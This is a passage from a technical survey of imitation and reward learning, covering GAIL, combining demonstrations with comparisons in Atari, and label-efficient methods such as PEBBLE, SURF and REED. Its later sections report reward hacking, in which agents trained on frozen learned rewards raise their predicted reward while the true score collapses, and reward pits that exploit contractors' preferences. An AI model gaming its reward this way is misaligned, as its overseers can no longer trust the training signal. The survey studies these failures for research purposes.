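These are "soft" versions of the action value and the value, in which the logarithm of a sum over actions replaces the maximum. The first line is the reward-rational choice formula for demonstrations with β = 1. An action whose soft value is 3.42 lower than another's is about one thirtieth as likely, so an occasional mistake by the demonstrator does not rule out the correct reward. The zero reward no longer fits the demonstrations, because under it the demonstrator would wander aimlessly. Rewards that differ only by shaping are still as hard to tell apart as before.

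The dynamics enter through P(s′ | s, a) in the second line and through the average in the constraint, which depends on the states the policy would reach. The standard method uses the environment's own dynamics in both places, so it relies on the matched-dynamics assumption.

The 2008 version gave each complete trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that this is identical to the later version when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the 2008 version counts the environment's randomness as entropy and so favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that causal entropy removes this preference by counting only the randomness of the choices.

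Both versions require a lot of computation, because each time the algorithm adjusts the reward, it has to solve a reinforcement learning problem to find the policy the new reward produces.

### Matching the expert's behaviour directly

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should pay for this if all they want is a policy. Their method, GAIL, skips the intermediate reward. It relies on the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

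ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

In the dry grid, the short way has an occupancy of 1 for going right from the start and 0.9 for going right from the ledge. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding the results gives the route's return, 1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The same calculation gives the return of any policy under any reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return even when the reward is unknown. An occupancy measure also determines the policy, because dividing ρ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of taking action a there. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) points out that this works only in states the policy visits.

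Ho and Ermon then worked out what someone gets by running inverse reinforcement learning and training a policy on the result. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and add a penalty ψ that discourages implausible cost functions. The final policy is the one that minimises

ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) − H(π)

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, H is the causal entropy, and ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, measures how far the policy's occupancy measure is from the expert's. With no penalty, the policy matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. Learning a reward function and then training a policy on it is therefore a way of matching occupancy measures, which an algorithm can also do directly.

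Matching occupancies also limits compounding error. Bergerault and colleagues bound how far the learner can fall short of the expert when rewards are at most 1 per step. The bound is ε / (1 − γ)² if ε is the cloning error, and ε / (1 − γ) if ε is the occupancy error. At γ = 0.99, the multipliers are 10,000 and 100. The cloning bound grows much faster with the length of the task, but the two errors measure different things, so the method with the smaller multiplier may not have the smaller shortfall.

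Exact matching is impractical with a small sample of demonstrations, because most state-action pairs never appear in the sample and the agent would have to avoid all of them. Earlier methods compared only the averages of hand-chosen features, which scales well but fails when the features leave out something important. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty for which ψ* is, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. That divergence measures how well the best possible classifier could tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, so they could estimate it by training a classifier.

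### The contest between policy and discriminator

The classifier, or *discriminator*, is a neural network D that looks at a state-action pair and outputs the probability that it came from the agent and not the expert. It trains to raise the following quantity, while the policy trains to lower it:

E_agent[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

The subscripts show whose behaviour each average covers, and λ sets how much the policy gains from acting randomly. Generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, use the same kind of contest. Training repeats three steps:

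1. The current policy acts in the environment and records the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step towards outputting 1 for these pairs and 0 for the expert's.
3. The policy takes a TRPO step with −log D(s, a) as its reward. TRPO limits how far the policy can move at once, which protects it from noisy estimates.

If a pair is three times as common in the agent's behaviour as in the expert's, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.75 and the agent receives a reward of 0.29. If it is three times as common in the expert's, the output is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The agent therefore learns to do more of what the expert does more often than it does. GAIL uses no explicit model of the dynamics, which affect training only through the experience collected in the first step.

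The reward −log D is always positive, so an agent can collect more reward by making an attempt last longer. This is another form of the arbitrary constant problem from the previous section. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) suggests that GAIL's built-in bias may have helped it on one of the paper's tasks, which makes GAIL's scores harder to interpret.

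GAIL returns a policy. Its discriminator is a poor substitute for a reward function because its output depends on the agent it is currently evaluating. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for the best discriminator, which implies that the output is ½ everywhere once the agent matches the expert. At that point every action earns the same reward, so a new agent trained on it would learn nothing about the task. The policy also doesn't adapt when conditions change. Chae and colleagues trained a version of GAIL in one simulated environment and tested it under different gravity or with a robot of different mass. Its performance dropped sharply as they moved further from the original settings.

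### How well it imitates

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated humanoid run. The experts were policies they had trained with TRPO on each task's true reward. Each demonstration was a trajectory of about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives the scores for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 per cent and the expert gets 100.

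| Task | Fewest demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Most demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 29% | 100% | 10 | 87% | 100% |
| Acrobot | 1 | 56% | 98% | 10 | 84% | 97% |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 62% | 97% | 10 | 76% | 98% |
| Reacher | 4 | 82% | −61% | 18 | 98% | 89% |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4% | 101% | 25 | 84% | 108% |
| Hopper | 4 | 1% | 101% | 25 | 95% | 100% |
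| Walker | 4 | 0% | 73% | 25 | 24% | 102% |
| Ant | 4 | 39% | 76% | 25 | 77% | 98% |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 107% | 240 | 59% | 108% |

With few demonstrations, GAIL did well on the walking and running robots, while cloning mostly failed. The feature-matching methods did worse than a random policy on Ant and reached only about half the expert's score on Humanoid. The exception to GAIL's success was Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than a random policy on this task. Rewarding some randomness in the policy raised GAIL's score to 28 per cent, still far below cloning's.

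The gap on the robots is large, but individual figures are less certain. The results for the five walking and running robots come from one trained policy per set of demonstrations, and cloning on Walker was erratic, scoring 89 per cent with 11 demonstrations but 19 per cent with 18. All the experts were programs trained in the same simulator as the imitators, so the experiments don't test learning from human demonstrators, who may misunderstand the environment.

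GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of practice. For Humanoid, the smallest set of demonstrations held about 4,000 state-action pairs, while the agent collected 75 million during training. For Hopper, the figures are 200 and 25 million. Ho and Ermon say that this amount of practice was comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. It may be acceptable in a simulator, but a physical robot would wear out or break things.

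### Less practice and fewer demonstrations

Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would reduce the practice needed, but later researchers repeatedly found that it barely helped. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the first updates undo much of what cloning achieved because the reward starts out random. They therefore initialise the reward as well, using the logarithm of the cloned policy's probability for each action, log π(a | s). If the expert follows the maximum-entropy formula, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), which is a shaped version of the true reward. Compounding error does little damage here because the reward only scores one action at a time.

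In tests on eight simulated control tasks, with three runs each, learning was about as fast after cloning the policy alone as with no preparation, and it was less stable on two tasks. Initialising both made learning faster and more stable. On four tasks, the method came close to the expert's performance with much less practice than existing methods needed.

Another source of waste is that TRPO learns only from the current policy's experience and discards the rest. *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor Critic Stabilization* (2025) identifies this as a main cause of GAIL's appetite for data and proposes reusing old experience. A further option is to learn a model of the dynamics and practise partly inside it. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared a method of this kind with OPT-AIL, a 2024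 method that learns no model, using 64 expert trajectories per task:

| Task | Practice steps, OPT-AIL | Practice steps, Li and colleagues | Return, GAIL | Return, Li and colleagues | Return, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 210,000 | 60,000 | 3,212 | 3,451 | 3,609 |
| Walker2d | 320,000 | 120,000 | 3,777 | 4,170 | 4,637 |
| Humanoid | 220,000 | 90,000 | 1,614 | 5,816 | 5,885 |

Ho and Ermon used hundreds of times as many steps, though the experts and versions of the tasks differ. GAIL may have scored low on Humanoid because it had much less practice than in 2016, when it matched the expert. Planning ahead can also reduce the practice needed. On a navigation task, the method in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* needed less than half as much as GAIL.

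Li and colleagues also analyse which approach needs fewer demonstrations. Cloning has to pick the right policy from all those the network could represent, while adversarial methods have to pick the right reward, which is often simpler. On Walker2d, halving the width of the reward network hardly affected the return, but cutting the policy network to a quarter of its width reduced the return from 4,170 to 705. Cloning has the advantage when the expert follows a simple, fixed rule in a very unpredictable environment, because it has to copy only the rule, not the range of situations that chance produces. Reacher does not obviously fit either description.

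Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reduced the demonstrations to one trajectory per task and left out the expert's actions. Their method first uses a small amount of random behaviour, 1 per cent of what the agent later collects, to learn which states lead easily to which others. It then rewards the agent for moving between states as the expert does, measuring the distance between two states by how hard it is to get from one to the other, so that a state on the wrong side of a wall doesn't count as close to the goal. The method reached expert-level results on several simulated robots. However, a full attempt at these tasks can last 1,000 steps, so one trajectory may contain more data than four of Ho and Ermon's. The clearer advance is that the agent can learn from states alone, as it would have to from a video.

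For humanoid robots, engineers often get better results by writing a reward for following a recorded movement than by using GAIL. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark for imitating whole-body motion, trained a simulated humanoid on 12 recorded movements, five times each, with either this kind of reward or GAIL's. The median error in joint positions was about 1.8 times as large with GAIL's reward. The benchmark now includes GAIL mainly for comparison and as a starting point for hybrids. Adversarial motion priors, a method based on GAIL, use the discriminator to encourage a natural style of movement, and *Booster Lab* (2026) uses them to train walking policies for real humanoids.

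### The demonstrator as a ceiling

None of these methods is designed to outperform the demonstrator. Foster and colleagues define the goal of imitation as performance close to the expert's, and the expert in their analysis can be any policy, good or bad. *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) likewise describes its approach as "merely competing with the expert". If an agent matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly, it gets the same return as the expert, including any losses from the expert's mistakes.

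Some of GAIL's scores are above 100 per cent, the expert's level, although its objective does not reward outperforming the expert. On Humanoid, the expert's returns had a standard deviation of 1,751, against 61 for the policy trained on 240 demonstrations. The policy may have scored higher by avoiding the expert's occasional bad attempts.

A method that recovers a reward has more room to improve on the demonstrator than one that only copies the demonstrator's actions. If the maximum-entropy formula is right and the demonstrator's mistakes are random, an agent can optimise the fitted reward without repeating them. Systematic mistakes are harder to remove, because the fitted reward will include them as part of the goal.

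Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, observe that GAIL learns a poor policy from poor demonstrations and that good ones are hard to find. Even professional basketball teams, for example, lose the ball about 14 times a game. Wu and colleagues therefore ask people to score how likely some of the demonstrated behaviour is to be optimal, and they give the better parts more weight in training.

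## Combining demonstrations with comparisons

Imitation is not designed to make an agent better than its demonstrator, and comparisons are of little use until the agent does something worth comparing. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations and comparisons so that each made up for the other's weakness. They kept most of the 2017 comparison method, which three of them had worked on.

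### Two problems with comparisons

One problem is exploration. An agent that starts by moving at random reaches few kinds of situation, so a judge comparing two clips of its play often has little reason to prefer either. In the adventure games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, so a judge who goes by the score has to call a tie.

The other problem is that a person can communicate little by comparing clips. Ibarz and colleagues estimate the rate at a few hundred bits per hour. Their annotators made about 750 comparisons an hour, and each choice between two clips carries at most one bit. A person demonstrating an Atari game picks one of 18 actions 15 times a second, which could convey up to 225,000 bits an hour. The true rate is far lower because players often repeat the same action, but it is still much higher than the rate for comparisons.

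Comparisons can still reveal things that demonstrations cannot, such as whether falling into the hole in the dry grid is worse than pacing back and forth. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* proves that comparisons narrow down the possible rewards more than demonstrations do, because they can rank any two trajectories, even ones with different starting states. However, the proof allows comparisons across all trajectories, far more than any person could make.

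### The training procedure

Training has a preparation phase (steps 1 to 5) and a main loop (step 6):

1. An expert game tester plays between three and nine episodes of the game, and the policy trains on the recordings.
2. The agent plays, and a program draws 500 random pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. A judge compares them.
3. In some experiments, the program adds 1,000 automatic labels, which rank clips from the demonstrations above clips from the agent.
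4. The reward model trains on all these labels, using the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
6. The agent plays for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed. The judge then compares some of the new clips, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far. This step repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps.

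The policy has to train on the demonstrations twice because the first round produces the behaviour that the judge compares, and the demonstrations can't be given meaningful rewards until those comparisons are made.

The learning algorithm is deep Q-learning from demonstrations, or DQfD, which Hester and colleagues published in 2018. Its network estimates the action value Q(s, a) of every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from a small share of random moves. The loss has three parts. The first pushes Q(s, a) towards the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

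r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The second part, the *margin term*, applies only to steps from the demonstrations:

max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, the maximum runs over all actions, and m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network values jumping at 2.0 and the best alternative at 1.6. The term is then (1.6 + 1) − 2.0 = 0.6. It reaches zero only when the network values the expert's action at least 1 higher than any other. Without this term, nothing in the recordings would keep the network from assigning high values to actions the expert never took. The third part keeps the network's weights small.

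The demonstrations stay in the training data permanently, so the margin term keeps pulling the policy towards the expert's choices even if the agent becomes a better player than the expert.

The automatic labels require no human time. The program pairs each of the 1,000 clips from step 2 with a random clip from the demonstrations and marks the demonstration clip as better. GAIL's discriminator also learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, but in this method the judge's comparisons can correct the result.

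Ibarz and colleagues chose all pairs at random. They found that choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed did no better and slowed training, so they used a single reward model.

### Results on nine Atari games

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 study. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because agents seldom get far in them by random exploration. They tested agents with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 comparisons, mostly with a simulated judge and three runs per condition. The table gives average scores for the game tester and for two kinds of agent. Both kinds learned from demonstrations, but one also used 6,800 simulated comparisons and automatic labels, while the other used the game's own score.

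| Game | Game tester | Agent with learned reward | Agent with game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

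Ibarz and colleagues describe the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, meaning better than those of one human tester, who lost at Pong by an average of eight points. In Breakout, the agents' average score was also above the tester's, but scores varied widely depending on whether an agent discovered how to tunnel the ball behind the wall. In the other six games, the agents scored well below the tester.

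Adding comparisons to demonstrations clearly helped. According to the paper's abstract, the combination beat pure imitation in seven games, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough. According to the results section, it did so in eight games, all except Private Eye. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously damaged what the agent had learned by imitation unless the program also supplied automatic labels.

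Adding demonstrations to comparisons helped most in games that are hard to explore. With comparisons alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels did not help in Hero. In Qbert, agents with demonstrations did better on about 1,100 labels than agents without them did on 6,800. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, made a significant difference, and half worked about as well as all of them. The automatic labels brought further gains in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but hurt performance in Breakout, where the tester never tunnelled behind the wall.

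Demonstrations also made agents worse at Enduro. Trained agents beat the tester at this game in every condition, so the margin term pulled them towards worse driving. When the researchers phased the term out, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents still needed the guidance.

The agents did badly at Seaquest for a different reason. The player's submarine must surface from time to time, and the agents never learned to do this. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, which was outweighed by the reward from extra time spent shooting enemies. The comparisons also didn't show how much more a player earns by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting. A judge who prefers a reward of 11 to a reward of 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10, so the reward model can learn the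 difference between 11 and 100 only from pairs that happen to link them.

The researchers estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. The full set of comparisons takes about nine hours at 750 an hour, while the recorded demonstrations last between 12 minutes for Breakout and 84 minutes for Qbert. The estimate excludes the time the tester had already spent learning to play the games well.

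### When people tried to guide exploration

In further runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compared clips, following the 2017 instruction to judge only the outcome visible in each one. Their labels led to better results than simulated labels only in BeamRider. Results were similar in most of the other games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

This was surprising because people might have been expected to do best in the games that are hard to explore. A person can reward an agent for heading towards an unexplored part of the map long before it scores. The labels show that the contractors did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But the learned rewards contained what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

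The shaping formula from the previous section suggests why this can happen. Under that formula, an agent that walks towards a door and back loses on the way back what it gained on the way there. People's comparisons don't have to balance in this way. If people prefer clips of the agent approaching the door and are indifferent to clips of it walking away, the agent can earn more reward by going back and forth than by opening the door.

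Smaller differences between contractors' preferences and the game score also caused problems. In Pong and Breakout, contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent therefore sometimes benefited from dropping the ball, because it could make an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive.

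### Telling mistakes from different aims

Ibarz and colleagues tried to separate four possible causes of a low score after training on human labels. The reward model may not fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximise the learned reward, the judge may make mistakes, or the judge may want something other than a high score.

To check the fit, they added up the learned reward and the game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and plotted one total against the other. If the two differ only in scale and by a constant, the points fall on a straight line. With rewards learned from simulated labels, the points came reasonably close to a line in most games, which rules out the first cause in those games. The table above shows the second cause in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent reached only 4,640 even with the game's score as its reward, compared with the tester's 33,220.

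Rewards learned from human labels did not track the score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge or Pong. In Qbert, they did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two within a clip, but they tracked the score well over 1,000 steps, so the lost detail did little harm.

The remaining possible explanations were the contractors' mistakes and their different aims. To measure the effect of mistakes alone, the researchers made the simulated judge answer wrongly at set rates and trained new agents. Errors at the contractors' rate, between 5 and 10 per cent, made little difference in most games but seriously harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes therefore account for part of the failure in that game, while different aims are the more likely explanation in Pong and Breakout.

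The separation is only approximate. The simulated errors were random, but people may make more mistakes on confusing clips. An answer that contradicts the score may be a slip or a considered preference, and the label is the same either way. There were also no repeated runs with human judges, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to chance.

### Training a new agent on a finished reward

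A reward model that has captured the task should be able to train another agent. Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This should have been easier than the original training because the reward model was already fully trained. But the new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

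The new agents were hacking the learned reward. The researchers suggest that mistimed rewards were part of the problem. The learned rewards matched the game score less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early or too late.

During the original training, new comparisons could close such loopholes, which was also the remedy for the long Pong rallies of 2017. Scores sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but the researchers found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop is effective against reward hacking in Atari games. The judge in these experiments was a program that looked up the true score, so it could recognise any exploit that lowered the score within a clip, which a person would have to notice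 in 1.7 seconds of play.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) focus on this kind of test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that if only the original agent behaves well, the method has learned a policy with the help of a reward function, and has not really learned a reward.

The researchers used simulated comparisons to train agents to run in the HalfCheetah task. They varied how long each agent practised, from 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. When the original agents practised longer, they performed better, but the new agents trained on the resulting rewards performed worse. The researchers attribute this to skilled agents producing mostly good clips, so that the labels cover little of a new agent's clumsy early behaviour.

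The researchers examined another failure more closely in a grid world with two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. Trained agents rarely visited the outer room, so few labels constrained the rewards there, and the reward model sometimes gave an unvisited square a higher reward than any visited one. With a single reward model, almost as many new agents did much worse than the originals as did much better. When the researchers averaged five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because averaging lowered these falsely high rewards. Longer practice did not make the problem significantly worse in the grid worlds, so the failure in HalfCheetah may have a different cause.

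Learned rewards can transfer poorly to new agents even when the labels cover behaviour at every level of skill. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) took clips from 20 stages in the training of expert agents and generated six kinds of simulated feedback on them. They then trained new agents on rewards that had been learned from this feedback and held fixed. In three of ten environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as Ant and Swimmer, the new agents did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

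They also found that agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how useful a learned reward would be. The learned rewards for Ant followed the true reward closely but produced disappointing agents, while those for Humanoid correlated weakly with it but produced nearly expert agents. Plots like those of Ibarz and colleagues therefore cannot replace testing a learned reward by training a new agent on it.

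A learned reward may be more robust if it starts from a designer's reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, new agents trained on the repaired rewards performed nearly optimally in traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose monitoring. However, the glucose agents got worse when they were trained for much longer than agents had been during the repair. The researchers advise training a new agent for the same number of steps as in the repair, which means the reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

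### Newer ways to combine the two

Researchers still usually combine the two kinds of feedback by fitting a reward model to demonstrations and then fine-tuning it on comparisons. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tried this on a simulated task in which a robot arm presses a button. They learned a reward from 50 demonstrations and fine-tuned it on comparisons from a simulated judge, but the arm never succeeded in more than about 20 per cent of attempts. When training switched from the demonstration loss to the comparison loss, the gradient, which determines how much the network's weights change, fell almost to zero, so the reward model stopped learning.

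Their solution is to leave the reward from demonstrations, r⁰, as it is and train a second network, r′, to correct it:

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a)

The comparisons are used to train only r′, so the loss function stays the same. Starting from the same reward learned from demonstrations, this method reached a 100 per cent success rate.

On robot-arm tasks where the agent knew the positions of the objects, though, a simple starting reward written by hand or one written by a language model worked better than one learned from demonstrations. Cao and colleagues explain that demonstrations cover only a narrow range of situations, so the reward gives poor guidance elsewhere. When 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, success on the button task was 99 per cent with a hand-written starting reward, 47 per cent with one from demonstrations and 16 per cent with none. The researchers also ran a test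 with five volunteers, who made 400 comparisons, but it used a hand-written starting reward, so it provides no evidence about combining demonstrations with real people's comparisons.

Another solution is to learn from both kinds of feedback at once. AILP, an earlier method, trains one reward model on GAIL's discriminator loss and the comparison loss together. According to *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these two losses may pull the model in conflicting directions. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid the conflict by turning everything into rankings. Their method, LEOPARD, assumes that a demonstration beats all the agent's attempts with probability

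P = exp(βR_demo) / (exp(βR_demo) + Σ exp(βR_agent))

The sum runs over the agent's attempts. For example, the probability is 0.84 if β is 1, the demonstration has a return of 3, and there are two attempts with returns of 1 and 0. With a single attempt, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. LEOPARD can also learn from failed demonstrations, which it ranks below the agent's attempts, and from rankings among the demonstrations.

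LEOPARD in effect applies the automatic labels of 2018 throughout training instead of only at the start. It can therefore have the same problem as the margin term did in Enduro, because it keeps ranking demonstrations above the agent's attempts after the agent outperforms the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues were unlikely to see this problem because their demonstrators were agents trained on the true reward.

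On four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each, LEOPARD clearly outperformed both AILP and the usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and then from comparisons. The test somewhat favoured LEOPARD, because the researchers set the amount of feedback at a level where it did moderately well and gave it rankings of the demonstrations, which the other methods could not use.

In both this study and that of Metz and colleagues, using more kinds of feedback did not always improve results. LEOPARD did best with demonstrations alone on two of the four tasks, though it did consistently well with demonstrations and comparisons together. When Metz and colleagues averaged the rewards from all six of their feedback types, agents trained on the result matched those trained on the best single type in HalfCheetah, but did no better than the average for single types in Walker2d.

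## How much human input the methods need

Most papers on learning from comparisons measure the resources a method needs by the number of labels. The hours people work and the steps the agent takes in the environment are separate resources, and a method can use less of one of the three by using more of another.

### Labels, hours and environment steps

Annotators in the 2018 Atari experiments made 750 comparisons an hour. At that rate, 50 labels take four minutes, 1,400 take just under two hours and 20,000 take about 27 hours. The real time is longer, because people also watch pairs they cannot rank. They also have to be available when the agent needs an answer. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out that if an agent asked about every piece of its behaviour, training would keep stopping until people replied.

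Environment steps are cheap in a simulator but costly on a physical robot.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, provide an example of how the costs trade off. Their method, MoP-RL, first learns to predict the environment's dynamics and then plans with those predictions. They compared it on a simple maze with PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021 that makes no such predictions:

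| | PEBBLE | MoP-RL |
|---|---|---|
| labels | 60 | 60 |
| attempts before the first label | 150 | 1,000 |
| attempts while learning the task | 200 | 30 |
| total attempts | 350 | 1,030 |
| success rate afterwards | 100% | 100% |

MoP-RL needed about a seventh as many attempts as PEBBLE to learn the task, but almost three times as many in total once initial exploration is counted. The researchers defend the higher total on the grounds that one dynamics model can serve many users with different preferences. If each new user requires 30 attempts with MoP-RL and 200 with PEBBLE, and both methods reuse their initial exploration, the totals are equal at five users and MoP-RL needs fewer from the sixth. More human input can also reduce the number of attempts needed. When the researchers added two demonstrations, MoP-RL succeeded every time after 18 attempts instead of 30.

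### Reusing past experience

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the reward model and loss function of 2017 but changed how the agent learns. The 2017 algorithms, like GAIL, discard old experience. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every step and learns from it repeatedly. The stored rewards come from older versions of the reward model, so PEBBLE recalculates all of them whenever new comparisons change the model.

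The other change comes before anyone has labelled anything. For 10,000 steps, the agent explores with a reward for novelty:

r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here sₖ is the k-th closest state to s among those the agent has already visited, so the agent gets more reward for reaching a state unlike the others. The first clips people see then show varied behaviour instead of random twitching, which makes people's answers more informative.

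On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 simulated labels did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. The researchers also updated the 2017 method to use a newer learning algorithm, PPO, but even with up to 2,100 labels it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. On the four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved PEBBLE's performance significantly, and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the updated 2017 method on two of the three tasks.

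The researchers then judged the behaviour themselves, spending at most an hour per task. They taught the Hopper robot to do a backflip with 50 labels, where the 2017 study had used 900. They also corrected a standard reward that gave a two-legged robot top scores even when it walked on one leg. After 200 labels, the robot walked on both. As in 2017, the evidence is video and the judges knew what result they wanted, so the eighteenfold reduction in labels for the backflip is only a rough indication.

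### Making more training data from each label

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added two techniques to PEBBLE that create extra training data without more human input. The first is *pseudo-labelling*, in which the reward model predicts the answers to pairs that nobody has judged. If the model assigns its predicted answer a probability of at least 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, training treats that answer as a real one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted partial returns must differ by at least 4.6 or 6.9, respectively, to reach these thresholds.

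A confident prediction can still be wrong, and training on it makes the mistake harder to correct. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.95 reduced performance.

The second technique is to crop the clips. From a pair of 50-step clips, the program might take steps 1 to 45 of one and 4 to 48 of the other and keep the person's original answer. This assumes the person would have judged the shorter clips the same way. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it fails if the robot falls over in the part the program cut off.

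On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, SURF used 400 simulated labels to match SAC trained on the true reward. PEBBLE needed 2,500 in its original paper. On a walking task, SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was greatest with only 50 or 100 labels.

### Reward models that predict the next state

An ordinary reward model learns only from labelled clips, a tiny part of what the agent experiences. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, also use the unlabelled experience to train the model to predict the effects of actions. In their method, REED, a network turns each state and action into a list of numbers, called a representation. One small layer uses the representation to predict that of the next state, and another uses it to predict the reward. The first prediction needs no labels, because the agent's experience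 includes the next state. Actions with similar results should have similar representations, so a label on one also affects the predicted reward for the others.

The researchers tried two ways of training the next-state prediction. The *distillation* variant brings the prediction as close as possible to the real next state. The *contrastive* variant learns to pick the real next state out of a set of candidates. They compared both with PEBBLE and SURF, using a simulated judge that made no mistakes and ten runs of each method. A score of 1 means the agent did as well, on average over all of training, as one trained on the true reward.

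| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | REED, distillation | REED, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 50 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | failed | 0.49 |
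| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.68 | failed | 0.65 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.25 | failed | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.48 | failed | 0.47 |

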